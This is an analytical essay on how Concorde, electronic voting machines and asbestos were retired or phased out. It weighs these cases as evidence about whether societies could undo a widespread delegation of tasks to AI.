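No other airliner could match Concorde's speed when British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, whereas other power stations replaced the electricity from Germany's closed reactors. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in under three and a half hours. The trip now takes about seven, and no airline has flown a supersonic aircraft since, as Kardoudi reports in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). Writers like Morrison cite Concorde because people seem to have lost an ability and put up with the loss.

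### Why there were so few Concordes

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. They made 20, of which 14 entered service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines.

Noise was one obstacle to selling more Concordes. An aircraft flying faster than sound squeezes the air into shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom all along the route. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. Residents made more than 5,000 damage claims, and the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, which limited Concorde mostly to ocean routes.

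The ban on supersonic flight over land came three years before Concorde's first commercial flight. In Collingridge's terms, regulators acted while control was still easy, because tests had revealed the main harm before any traveller relied on the aircraft. Noise and fuel use, which was far higher per passenger than a subsonic jet's, both kept the fleet small. A large fleet flying between inland cities would have been much harder to withdraw.

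### What ended the service

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Morrison correctly writes that Concorde was retired after a fatal crash, but leaves out that the airlines first modified the aircraft and put it back into service in November 2001. British Airways also spent £14 million on new interiors, which suggests it had not yet decided to retire the aircraft.

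The crash hurt the business. Air France's chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said Concorde had been profitable until the accident but not since, according to FlightGlobal. However, the attacks of September 2001 happened while Concorde was still out of service, so it is impossible to tell from the later figures how much of the decline came from fear of Concorde and how much from a general fall in business travel. By early 2003, demand for premium fares was down 37%. British Airways was selling just under half its Concorde seats, and Air France's flights went from about half full to 20% full once the Iraq war began.

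Meanwhile, maintenance costs were rising. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for Concorde from the original manufacturers, told the airlines to expect to spend £40 million more over the next few years than they had projected. Part of the problem was that the fleet was so small. A new cockpit security door cost as little as $25,000 for a Boeing but $300,000 for a Concorde.

Shared costs also made each airline depend on the other. Suppose that supporting Concorde costs $F$ a year, however many aircraft are flying. Each of the 12 aircraft left in 2003 then has to earn $F/12$. If Air France withdraws its five, each of British Airways' seven has to earn $F/7$, which is 71% more. Increasing returns help to protect a technology with many users, but they made Concorde easier to lose because only two airlines flew it.

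British Airways and Air France both announced Concorde's retirement on 10 April 2003. In its *Concorde announcement* (2003), British Airways called the decision commercial, citing falling revenue and rising maintenance costs. It did not list fuel among its reasons, probably because Concorde's high fuel consumption was nothing new. Dawn reported that Air France's chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, also blamed a widening gap between costs and receipts.

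Three weeks later British Airways' chairman, Lord Marshall, told The Times that Airbus had forced the retirement by refusing to support Concorde beyond October. He said British Airways would have been keen to continue if the French had shared the extra maintenance costs. He also claimed that Airbus wanted to move its Concorde staff to more profitable work (Webster, 2003, *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde*).

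Marshall had an interest in blaming somebody else, since many people in Britain wanted Concorde to keep flying. But his account is plausible, because an airline cannot operate an aircraft without parts, and Air France itself said it had decided "in close conjunction with Airbus". Air France's later actions also suggest that empty seats were not the only reason it stopped flying Concorde. FLYER (2003) reported that the airline planned to suspend flights at the end of May unless demand picked up. By 1 May its flights were at least 70% full, but it still stopped on 31 May. British Airways flew its last commercial service on 24 October, and the last Concorde flight landed at Filton, near Bristol, on 26 November.

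The most likely explanation is that weak revenue left the airlines unwilling to pay for more maintenance, and Airbus's refusal then set the retirement date. This ended service only a few years early, because the aircraft were due to fly until about 2007. Supersonic passenger travel ended for good because nobody had built a successor. Smith (2003), in *Concorde and the mothballing of ambition*, considered this the real problem and thought Concorde itself was long outdated. The ban on overland supersonic flight is a better explanation for the missing successor than the crash, because it shrank the market for any supersonic airliner. The crash cannot explain it, since the last Concorde had left the factory two decades earlier, in 1979.

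### What passengers lost

A passenger who left London on Concorde at 10:30 a.m. could land at about 9:00 a.m. New York time, early enough for a full day's work. A seven-hour flight leaving at the same time lands at 12:30 p.m.

The special fares British Airways offered with its announcement give some idea of what the faster crossing was worth. A Concorde return cost £3,999. Flying business class one way and Concorde the other cost £2,999, a saving of £1,000, or roughly £290 for each extra hour in the air. Taking first class for the slower leg saved £500, and economy saved £2,000. These were restricted promotional tickets, so ordinary fares were presumably higher.

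British Airways' chief executive said that more than two-thirds of Concorde's passengers were business travellers, and banks in London and New York were cutting tens of thousands of jobs at the time. Subsonic aircraft, which nearly everyone already used, kept flying between the two cities, so passengers lost only the faster journey.

### Prestigious but not entrenched

British Airways carried about 2.5 million people on Concorde in 27 years, an average of around 250 a day. The 12 aircraft remaining in 2003 had a total of about 1,200 seats. It is hard to name a business, apart from Concorde's own suppliers, that had to reorganise when the aircraft stopped flying.

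Most of the usual sources of entrenchment were weak. Concorde used ordinary airports, and passengers needed no equipment or training to switch to another flight. British Airways wrote off £84 million on the retirement, but Richard Branson, the chairman of its rival Virgin Atlantic, said British Airways had originally paid £1 for each aircraft. The 1962 treaty might have been a legal obstacle. Jock Lowe, a former chief pilot at British Airways, said it obliged Britain and France to keep supporting Concorde even if one of them wanted to withdraw, and he thought British Airways should have invoked it.

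People did admire Concorde and want it to exist. Branson offered to take over British Airways' aircraft for £1 each and called Concorde an important symbol of British innovation. British Airways sold all 1,000 of its discount tickets on the day they went on sale. Lowe took this as proof that Concorde could make a profit for several more years with better promotion. But demand for a last chance to fly is poor evidence of steady demand, since travellers who depended on the speed would already have been filling the seats.

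Prestige can keep a technology in use after it stops making money, especially when governments pay for it. A technology that people depend on is hard to remove even if nobody admires it, as with lead in petrol. When Concorde was retired in 2003, it still had admirers who wanted it to keep flying, but very few people depended on it.

Concorde still counts against the ratchet claim, which holds that societies abandon a technology only when something better replaces it. When Concorde retired in 2003, its regular passengers had to take slower flights, and 23 years later they still cannot buy a supersonic ticket. Two governments had invested public money and national pride in the aircraft, but neither kept it flying. A defender of the claim can answer that subsonic jets had always been the better technology for almost everyone, because they were cheaper and flew to more places. On this view, airlines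 had chosen subsonic jets decades earlier, and Concorde was an exception that ended in 2003.

Which side is right depends on whether "better" means faster or better value, so the Concorde case cannot settle the argument about substitutes. It shows that a few users can lose something they value without getting an equal replacement, and that the rest of society may hardly be affected. This is weak support for Morrison's wider argument, because many more people and organisations would depend on AI if delegation to it were widespread.

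### Why museum aircraft do not preserve the service

Eighteen of the 20 Concordes survive, nearly all of them on public display, but an airline would need much more than the aircraft to fly one again.

To fly again, Concorde would first need a certificate of airworthiness and a company to take responsibility for the design. Heritage Concorde, an enthusiasts' website, reports that Airbus was unwilling to pass the certificate to another company. If so, Branson could not have run a service even if he had obtained the aircraft. Belgium similarly depends on Engie if it wants to restart its closed reactors.

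The airline would also need parts. An auction in 2004 dispersed many of the components that had kept Concorde flying, and a museum in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, now has more than ten tonnes of them, including an engine and a landing-gear leg. A manufacturer would have to make new parts, test them and get them approved for a handful of aircraft. To build new Concordes, it would have to recreate a production line that closed in 1979, much as NASA would have to recreate one for the Saturn V engines Morrison mentions.

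People with the right skills were still available in 2003. Lowe pointed to recently retired engineers who would have been willing to help Virgin. Nobody has flown or maintained a Concorde in service for 23 years, so a new operator would have to train pilots and engineers with few experienced people to teach them.

The airframes have aged too. Air France scrapped one Concorde in 1994 partly because of corrosion, while the rest of the fleet was still flying. A museum can keep an aircraft looking good without the inspections and repairs that make it safe to fly. Taipower had the same problem with its closed reactors at Jinshan.

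A newly built Concorde would also lack the original aircraft's exemption from US noise limits for take-off and landing. The 1978 rule that set those limits exempted only Concordes that had flown before 1980.

### Supersonic projects and rules in late 2026

Companies that want to restore supersonic travel are designing new aircraft instead of reviving Concorde, and the US government is changing the rules for them. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by that December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the rule the FAA proposed in July, would let operators fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure on the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde's boom works out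 to about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed limit.

One way to meet the limit is a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 760 miles per hour at sea level but only about 660 in the cold air where these aircraft cruise. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it bends upwards. If the aircraft is flying more slowly than sound travels at the ground, the wave turns back before reaching it. In still air, the fastest it can fly as a multiple of the local speed of sound is therefore about

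$$M = \frac{760}{660} \approx 1.15$$

That is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner, but much slower than Concorde. The exact figure depends on winds and temperature. Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1.

The FAA still has to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and does not expect the overland rule alone to lead anyone to apply for certification of a new airliner. It planned to propose those standards later in 2026 and finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March that would also require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose boom does not reach the ground, but the Senate has not acted on it.

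NASA's experimental X-59 is designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its long, narrow nose spreads out the shock waves, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump about as loud as a car door closing. It first flew in October 2025 and broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026. By September it had reached 1.53 times the speed of sound, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026).

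NASA has not yet shown that the thump is quiet enough. dpa-AFX reports in *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* that sonic booms from an accompanying aircraft drowned out the X-59 on early flights. NASA next plans to measure the noise on the ground and then fly over communities to see how people react. The X-59 will never carry passengers. The FAA's proposal would not allow even a softened boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the agency wants more research first.

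Boom is developing Overture, a passenger aircraft meant to fly at Mach 1.7. On 21 November 2026 it ran a prototype of the engine's core, the central part that burns the fuel, for the first time. According to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026), the company plans to use the core first in gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, with deliveries from mid-2027. Selling turbines could bring in money and give the core many hours of use before it has to power an airliner, but Kardoudi reports that Boom has lost a deal with one customer, Crusoe.

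Boom still has to complete and certify the full engine and its aircraft, Overture. It had aimed for 2029, but United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that this was "not going to happen", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Overture's planned top speed is lower than Concorde's.

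## Electronic voting: returning to paper

Electronic voting is closer to delegation to AI than the other retirements that sceptics cite. Several governments handed the recording and counting of votes to machines whose workings neither voters nor polling staff could inspect, and later gave the job back to people using paper. Unlike Concorde's passengers, who had only slower flights to fall back on, voters could return to an older method that did nearly everything the machines did, though counting took longer.

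### The Dutch machines and the campaign against them

Dutch law had allowed voting machines since 1965, and from 1994 the government promoted electronic ones. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) reports that local authorities liked the easy push-button voting, the quick results and the chance to run fewer polling stations. Hardly anyone objected. In the March 2006 council elections, 97.7% of municipalities used machines, according to *Voting with confidence* (Election Process Advisory Commission, 2007), the report of an official inquiry.

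Most of the machines came from the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed a button for a candidate, and the machine stored the vote in its memory and added up the totals when the polls closed. It kept no paper record, so in a recount it could only print the same result again. Officials could compare the votes for candidates with the votes for parties and with the number of votes cast, but all these figures came from the same machine, so a machine that moved votes between parties would pass the check.

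The technical rules of 1997 required a provable failure rate of one in a million for storing votes, but they did not mention recounts and paid little attention to fraud. Only one institute, TNO, saw the source code, and the public could not read its test reports. The interior ministry also lacked the technical capacity to regulate the machines, which gave the vendors too much influence over the standards, according to NDI's *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands*. (NDI, the National Democratic Institute, is an American organisation that supports democracy abroad.)

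Around June 2006 the hacker Rop Gonggrijp founded a campaign group called "We don't trust voting computers". The group obtained some Nedap machines, took them apart and worked out how their software functioned. It presented its findings on national television on 4 October, seven weeks before a general election. Anyone with access to the inside of a machine could replace its program chips and make it count falsely, with almost no risk of detection. The group programmed one machine to play chess to show that they were ordinary computers. It also found that the display emitted radio signals that could reveal a person's vote to somebody listening nearby. Documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests showed how much of the election process the authorities had outsourced to suppliers, according to NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*.

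The minister had the chips replaced with ones that nobody could reprogram, and asked the intelligence service to investigate the radio signals. The service found a much worse problem in a touchscreen machine made by another company, Sdu, where someone outside the polling station might be able to reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which served about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts borrowed spare Nedap machines, and others used paper ballots. The districts that switched to paper are the best evidence that the fallback still worked, because they had only weeks to prepare.

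Two official inquiries followed. The first concluded in April 2007 that the government had too little expertise, depended too much on outside parties and had ignored earlier warnings. The second, by the Election Process Advisory Commission, favoured paper in its report of 27 September because every voter can understand and observe the process. On 1 October an Amsterdam court, ruling in a case the campaigners had brought, withdrew the approval of all Nedap machines. Later that month parliament withdrew the rules under which the ministry could have approved new ones. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) reports that Nedap appealed without success.

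### Why the Dutch did not build a better machine

The commission had not meant to end electronic voting. It proposed a ballot printer, where voters would make their choice, check the printed ballot and put it in a box. A separate scanner would then count the ballots. The commission rejected the American idea of a machine that stores each vote electronically and also prints it, partly because such a machine still relies on software to store the vote correctly. Jacobs and Pieters add that the electronic and paper records might differ, and someone would then have to decide which counted.

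The printer would have solved the problem of checking votes, but its display still gave off radio signals. A shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kilograms. The government would also have had to test thousands of printers individually and keep mobile phones away from polling stations.

New machines would also have been expensive. The commission estimated that printers, ballot boxes and scanners for 9,000 polling stations, with a reserve, would cost about €60.9 million before any custom software or shielding. It expected shielding to at least double the price of a printer. For 10,000 printers at €4,200 each, that adds at least €42 million, bringing the total to over €100 million for equipment used about once a year. IT World Canada reported that the ministry decided new machines offered "insufficient added value over voting by paper and pencil".

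On 16 May 2008 the government chose paper. It also wanted to test having polling staff enter the paper votes into a counting machine, but parliament refused, so people went back to counting by hand. Jacobs was involved in these decisions as a member of the commission and head of the experts who rejected the printer, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

Returning to paper had drawbacks. Manual counting is slow and prone to error, and municipalities told the commission that paper voting needs many more staff. About 0.3 to 0.4% of paper votes were blank or invalid. Blind voters could use a machine with audio but could not fill in a paper ballot unaided. Public confidence does not seem to have suffered. In 2010, observers from OSCE/ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of Europe's main security organisation, reported high confidence in the election administration.

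Paper has also survived new attempts to replace it. In June 2016 the lower house voted down a bill that would have allowed an experiment with ballot printers and scanners, according to an update to cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015). Computer Weekly reports that somebody in the Netherlands proposes voting machines or internet voting every few years. The commission had recommended internet voting for Dutch citizens abroad, but International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that collects data on elections, found in December 2023 that these voters still had to return their ballots by post.

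### The German court's test

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the parliamentary election of 2005. Two people challenged the result, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) requires that citizens can check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The judges based this requirement on the principle that elections are public, which they derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law.

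Under this test, a voter must be able to confirm that the machine recorded the vote correctly, at least in a form that people could use for a recount. An on-screen message is not enough, because it could appear even if the machine had stored something else. Officials and interested citizens must also be able to check the result. A printout of the totals shows only that the machine processed as many votes as there were voters, so they cannot use it to check the result.

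The judges thought software deserved this strictness because a single error can spread so far. Falsifying a paper election on a large scale takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. One altered program can change every vote on a voting machine, and the same fault can affect every machine that runs the program.

Germany's interior ministry had argued that testing, seals and secure storage made the machines as safe as paper. The judges replied that such measures cannot make up for the fact that citizens cannot check the count themselves. Publishing the source code would not help much either, since only specialists could evaluate it, and they would do so long before election day.

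The judges accepted that the machines could prevent accidental invalid votes and counting errors, but so could machines that also kept a separate record for voters to check. They found no constitutional right to a result soon after the polls close, and officials had usually announced a provisional one within hours without machines. The court accepts less public scrutiny of postal voting because it allows more people to take part, but it found no comparable reason for allowing less scrutiny of the machines.

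The complainants did not have to show that any machine had miscounted, and the court let the 2005 result stand. The court ruled against the machines because citizens could not check them, so a more accurate machine with the same flaw would also have failed. This is an unusual reason to retire a technology. Regulators restricted lead and CFCs because of evidence of harm, but here it was enough that citizens could not find out whether harm had occurred.

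The judgment still allows electronic voting. A machine could print each vote for the voter to check and then keep the paper, or a scanner could count ballots that voters had marked by hand. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that campaigned against the machines, called the requirements a de facto ban because they remove the economic reason for using the machines. That seems about right, since a town that has to print, store and sometimes count paper saves little by also buying computers.

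Germany had less to undo than the Netherlands. It used electronic voting machines in 39 voting districts in 2005, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009), while most of the country voted on paper. Earlier mechanical machines had failed to catch on because they saved too little time to justify their cost.

### Ireland's unused machines

Ireland tried Nedap voting machines in some constituencies in 2002 and then bought enough for the whole country. It planned to use them nationally in the 2004 European and local elections but dropped the plan amid doubts about their transparency and security. In 2006 an independent commission recommended against using the system until its hardware and software were changed. The government ended the project in April 2009.

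Buying and developing the system cost €51.3 million, according to *Termination of Major ICT Projects*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. By May 2009 total spending had reached €54.4 million, including €41 million for the machines and about €3.2 million for storage and transport. Officials had rented storage space in 20 areas, and one lease ran until 2029. In 2012 a recycling company paid the state €70,267 for all the equipment, including 7,500 voting machines. This was about €9 per machine, or a little over 0.1% of the project's cost. The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped* reports that nobody offered to buy the machines for use in elections.

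The government abandoned the machines despite the money already spent, because using them would have required spending more. It had considered modifying them and adding a paper record that voters could check, but the minister, John Gormley, said the extra cost was not justified. The auditor agreed that abandoning a failing project is right if it avoids further waste. It probably helped that Gormley led the Green Party and had not bought the machines himself. Collins recalls in *Ten-year saga with huge cost to taxpayer* that the former prime minister Bertie Ahern was still defending them on his last day in office.

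Ireland is nevertheless weak evidence that a society can give up an entrenched technology, because its voters never depended on the machines and most had never used one. The Irish decision was more important for its effect abroad, which suggests that abandoning a technology can spread from one user to the next, as adoption does. Dutch citizens and politicians began to question their own machines after Ireland judged the same make unfit for use, and Dutch and German campaigners then exchanged ideas. When the Netherlands and Germany stopped using Nedap machines, Ireland had even less chance of selling its own.

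### Paper records in the United States

American election officials mostly kept their machines and added paper. In 2016, most counties in nine states mainly used paperless machines, and the places that relied on them made up about 22% of the electorate, according to Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'*. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), published in February, projects that in November 2026 4% of voters will have no paper record of their vote, 69% will mark a paper ballot by hand, and 27% will use a machine that marks one for them. It bases these shares on the equipment in each place.

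Sources differ on where the last paperless machines are. Votebeat (2025) lists Louisiana, the only state without paper ballots statewide, and a handful of mostly rural counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana that cannot afford replacements. Sherman (2026) mentions only Louisiana, where officials have tried for years to replace the machines but have been hindered by political infighting. In these accounts, the machines remain in use because officials have struggled to pay for replacements or agree on them.

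Georgia is an example of a return to paper that stalled partway. In 2019 it bought a $107 million system in which touchscreens print a ballot with a readable list of the voter's choices and a QR code. Scanners count the code, which voters cannot read. In 2024 legislators banned the use of QR codes in the official count starting in July 2026, but they never provided the money to remove them. *With midterms looming, Georgia fails to make election security upgrades* (Niesse, 2025) reports an estimated cost of $66 million.

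Georgia law already required counties to fall back on paper ballots if the touchscreens became impossible or impracticable to use. But many local officials feared changing the main voting method a few months before the midterm elections. In May the State Election Board rejected a switch to hand-marked ballots, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State Election Board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026) reports. Legislators then postponed the ban until January 2027, and Georgia voted on the old system once more. An audit of the 4.2 million ballots found 204 discrepancies, only 14 of them from ballots printed by the touchscreens. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) adds that a committee must recommend a new system by 31 January, for use in the 2028 elections.

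The audit gives no reason to think the machines miscounted. But many critics object to the QR codes because voters cannot read what the scanner counts. The readable list might have satisfied the German judges, because they allowed machine counting if people could recount the votes from a record the voter had checked.

### What made the return possible

Paper voting had never disappeared. Dutch law still allowed it, a few municipalities still used it, and citizens abroad voted by post. Most Germans and nearly all Irish voters had never stopped voting on paper. Nobody had to reconstruct a forgotten procedure, as engineers would have to if they built another Concorde.

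Paper voting is also easy to learn. Polling staff check that a person may vote, hand over a ballot, watch the box and count the votes. Dutch elections need over 30,000 staff on polling day, so a method that required long training would have been hard to bring back. Ireland's voting machines, by contrast, had to be explained, and the government spent €2.6 million on informing the public about them.

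Counting can happen in thousands of places at once. If $V$ is the number of votes, $S$ the number of polling stations and $r$ the number of ballots a team counts per hour, the count takes

$$t = \frac{V}{S\,r}$$

Dutch voters cast about 9.85 million votes at about 9,000 polling stations in the 2006 general election, or roughly 1,100 votes per station. A team that counted 600 ballots an hour would finish in under two hours. Dutch ballots are very large, so the real rate may be lower, but even at half that speed the count would take less than four hours. The commission expected a scanner to need 15 to 30 minutes. Returning to hand counting therefore added a few hours of work on election night, plus the wages of the extra staff.

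Elections also happen only occasionally. The Dutch hold about one a year, which left time to print ballots and recruit people. Germany had no such pause when it closed its reactors, because the grid needed replacement power at once. But a fixed election date can delay a change, as it did in Georgia, because officials who switch too late cannot practise before the real vote.

Finally, there was almost no competition of the kind Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive the adoption of AI. Those who kept the machines gained no advantage over those who gave them up. A town that counts by hand does not lose voters to a town that counts faster, and a country does not become poorer than its neighbours because it announces results later. Nedap wanted to keep its business, but it could only appeal to courts and ministers who did not need its machines to reach a decision.

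These conditions made it possible to go back to paper, but somebody also had to prove that the machines were unsafe. The Dutch government had too little expertise to do this, and the campaigners supplied it by buying the machines and opening them up. *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) also stresses that trust in the Dutch machines depended on the public administration around them as well as on the technology.

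### Countries that kept electronic voting

Brazil and India still vote on electronic machines, probably in part because paper elections had worked less well there than in the Netherlands. In Brazil, counting was slow and open to fraud, and many people with little schooling spoiled their ballots by accident. In India, gangs sometimes seized polling stations and stuffed the ballot boxes, which is harder with a machine that limits how fast anyone can cast votes. Going back to paper could bring these problems back. In the Netherlands, fewer than one paper vote in 200 was blank or invalid, so machines had much less to improve.

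India and Brazil have both faced demands for a paper record. India's machines now print a slip that the voter can see before it drops into a sealed box. This addresses part of the German court's objection and lets India keep the machines. Brazil's lower house rejected printed records in 2021.

Estonia offers internet voting alongside paper. The voter's computer encrypts the vote with the election's public key and signs it with a private key on the voter's smartcard, which proves the vote comes from an eligible person. Since polling stations still accept paper ballots, Estonia could end internet voting without rebuilding anything. It keeps the system because many voters find it convenient and the same cards give them access to other public services.

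The Dutch commission thought internet voting unsuitable for the general public because nobody can guarantee that a person voting at home is alone. Estonia reduces the risk of coercion by letting people vote again and counting only their last vote. Its system would still have trouble meeting the German test, since few citizens could check the encryption without expert help. Estonians who vote online must trust the specialists who run and inspect the system, but they can still vote on paper instead.

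## Asbestos: banning new use while the old stock stays

Ireland could sell its abandoned voting machines to a recycling company. Asbestos is much harder to get rid of, because builders made it part of walls, roofs, pipes and ceilings. Governments that banned it generally ended new use and left the asbestos already installed in place.

Asbestos is a group of natural minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. Britain used it extensively for about 150 years. The first *Post Implementation Review of the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* (2017), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes asbestos as plentiful, versatile and ideal for fireproofing and insulation. White asbestos, or chrysotile, starts to decompose only at about 450°C and resists alkalis very well, according to Luniewski (2017). Cement is alkaline, so manufacturers could mix the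 fibres into it to reinforce roofing sheets and pipes. They also put brown asbestos into insulation board for fire protection. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, cites an estimate that Britain imported over six million tonnes of fibre during the last century.

### Why the harm takes decades to appear

Asbestos in good condition releases few fibres. Drilling, sawing or breaking it puts fibres into the air, and people who breathe them can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lung and is almost always fatal. Many fibres are too long for the lung's scavenger cells to swallow, so they stay in the lung for years, causing inflammation and damaging the DNA of nearby cells. A cell usually needs several harmful changes to become cancerous. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026)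 gives a typical delay of 30 years or more between exposure and disease.

The delay makes exposure more dangerous for the young, who have longer to develop the disease. The Work and Pensions Committee's *The Health and Safety Executive's approach to asbestos management* (2022), a report by British MPs, quotes a scientific committee on what the same dose does at different ages. A child first exposed at 5 has about 3.5 times the lifetime risk of mesothelioma of an adult first exposed at 25, and about 5 times that of an adult first exposed at 30. Both ratios fit a simple rule in which the risk grows with the fourth power of the years a person has left, if everyone dies at 80:

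$$\left(\frac{75}{55}\right)^4 \approx 3.5 \qquad \left(\frac{75}{50}\right)^4 \approx 5.1$$

Asbestos fits Collingridge's dilemma better than leaded petrol does. Britain began regulating asbestos factories in the 1930s but used the most asbestos between 1950 and 1980, when most of the resulting deaths were still decades away. By the 2010s Britain had banned all asbestos, but annual mesothelioma deaths were about ten times as high as in the early 1970s.

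### Bans, exemptions and working mines

Iceland introduced the first national ban in 1983. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. An EU-wide ban took effect in 2005, and Canada, once a leading producer, followed in 2018.

The US stopped using nearly all new asbestos before it had a comparable ban. Consumption of raw fibre fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to an estimated 50 tonnes in 2025. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, attributes the fall to health concerns and legal liability, which led manufacturers to adopt other materials. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* lists substitutes that builders could use, including plastic pipes, fibreglass shingles and mineral wool.

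In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Imports of raw fibre had to stop that May, but some plants that make chlorine from salt water got more time to replace their asbestos diaphragms, which keep the chlorine away from the sodium hydroxide that forms alongside it. Most of these plants have until 2029 and the rest until 2036. Sheet gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material may contain asbestos until the end of 2037.

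These dates could still change. The EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Industry groups then argued in a federal appeals court that the rule went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026) reports that the judges at the 1 June 2026 hearing asked only whether these groups had the right to sue, and that they seemed ready to side with the EPA. The case was still open later that month, when one of the challengers, the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), asked to file more evidence of its right to sue.

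Outside the countries with bans, asbestos is still an ordinary building material. Mines produced about 960,000 tonnes in 2025, of which Russia supplied 310,000, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. World consumption was 930,000 tonnes, less than half the 2000 level, and Flanagan expects Asian demand for cement pipes and roofing sheets to continue. Figures for individual countries are uncertain. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), published by IBAS, which campaigns for a worldwide ban, reports that an apparent fall in Russian output disappeared when newer data arrived.

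Practice can lag years behind the law, as it has in Brazil. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. The state of Goiás then gave the asbestos mine there five years to stop, starting only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan. They had not done so by the end of September 2025, and the mine was still exporting asbestos.

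### Three end points and a model of the stock

Getting rid of asbestos can mean ending new installation, removing what is already in place, or ending the harm it causes. Britain stopped installing asbestos in 1999 but is still far from doing the other two. Even when a ban on new use succeeds, people can go on depending on the old material, or dying from it, for generations. A building with asbestos fireproofing still relies on it for protection, and replacing it means taking apart the walls and ceilings that contain it. CFCs left in old equipment are a similar problem, and AI components embedded in other systems could become one.

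A simple model shows how long the stock can last. Let $S_0$ be the amount in place when new use ends and $r$ the share of the remaining stock that people remove each year. After $t$ years the remaining stock is

$$S(t) = S_0 e^{-rt}$$

If $r$ is 2%, half the stock remains after $\ln 2/0.02$, or about 35 years, and a tenth remains after about 115 years. The decline slows because each year's removals are a fixed share of a shrinking stock. Actual removal could speed up when many buildings of the same age reach the end of their lives, or slow down if the remaining asbestos is the hardest to find.

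Official estimates of the number of non-domestic premises in Britain containing asbestos fell from about 500,000 in 2002 to 310,000 in 2022. If the two estimates are comparable, the rate of decline $r$ is $\ln(500/310)/20$, or about 2.4% a year. But HSE gave a range of 210,000 to 410,000 for 2022, which implies a rate between 1% and 4.3%.

| Share removed each year | Half remains after | A tenth remains after |
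|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (Britain, highest 2022 estimate) | 70 years | 232 years |
| 2.4% (Britain, best 2022 estimate) | 29 years | 96 years |
| 4.3% (Britain, lowest 2022 estimate) | 16 years | 53 years |
| 10% (nine tenths removed in 23 years) | 7 years | 23 years |

Nobody inspected all these buildings, and HSE calls its estimates "highly uncertain". It planned to improve them with data on building age, which would show which premises are old enough to contain asbestos but not which ones do. The estimates also leave out homes. They count premises instead of tonnes, so a school with one asbestos panel counts as much as a school full of it. The quantity of asbestos may therefore be falling faster than the number of buildings that contain it.

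Poland stopped using asbestos products in 1998, and its current national programme, which began in 2009, aims to remove all of them by the end of 2032 (Klojzy-Karczmarczyk and Staszczak, 2022, *The pace of removing asbestos-containing products in Poland*). Removing even nine tenths of the stock in those 23 years would mean removing about 10% of what remains each year. Poland subsidises removal for building owners and tracks progress through a national database. Owners have to report their asbestos every year, though a draft law would replace this with a single declaration that they update after changes. A database like this misses whatever owners fail to report, so the recorded stock can grow when they report it later, even while contractors are removing material.

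Poland will probably miss its target. According to *Asbestos in Poland*, a personal web page (michaszko, 2026), the national audit office reported in 2023 that removal would take more than 50 years in certain cities. If those cities remove the same tonnage every year, they are removing less than 2% of their present stock annually. Although Poland's plan is far more ambitious than Britain's, the pace of removal in those cities looks much like Britain's.

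### Why removal is slow

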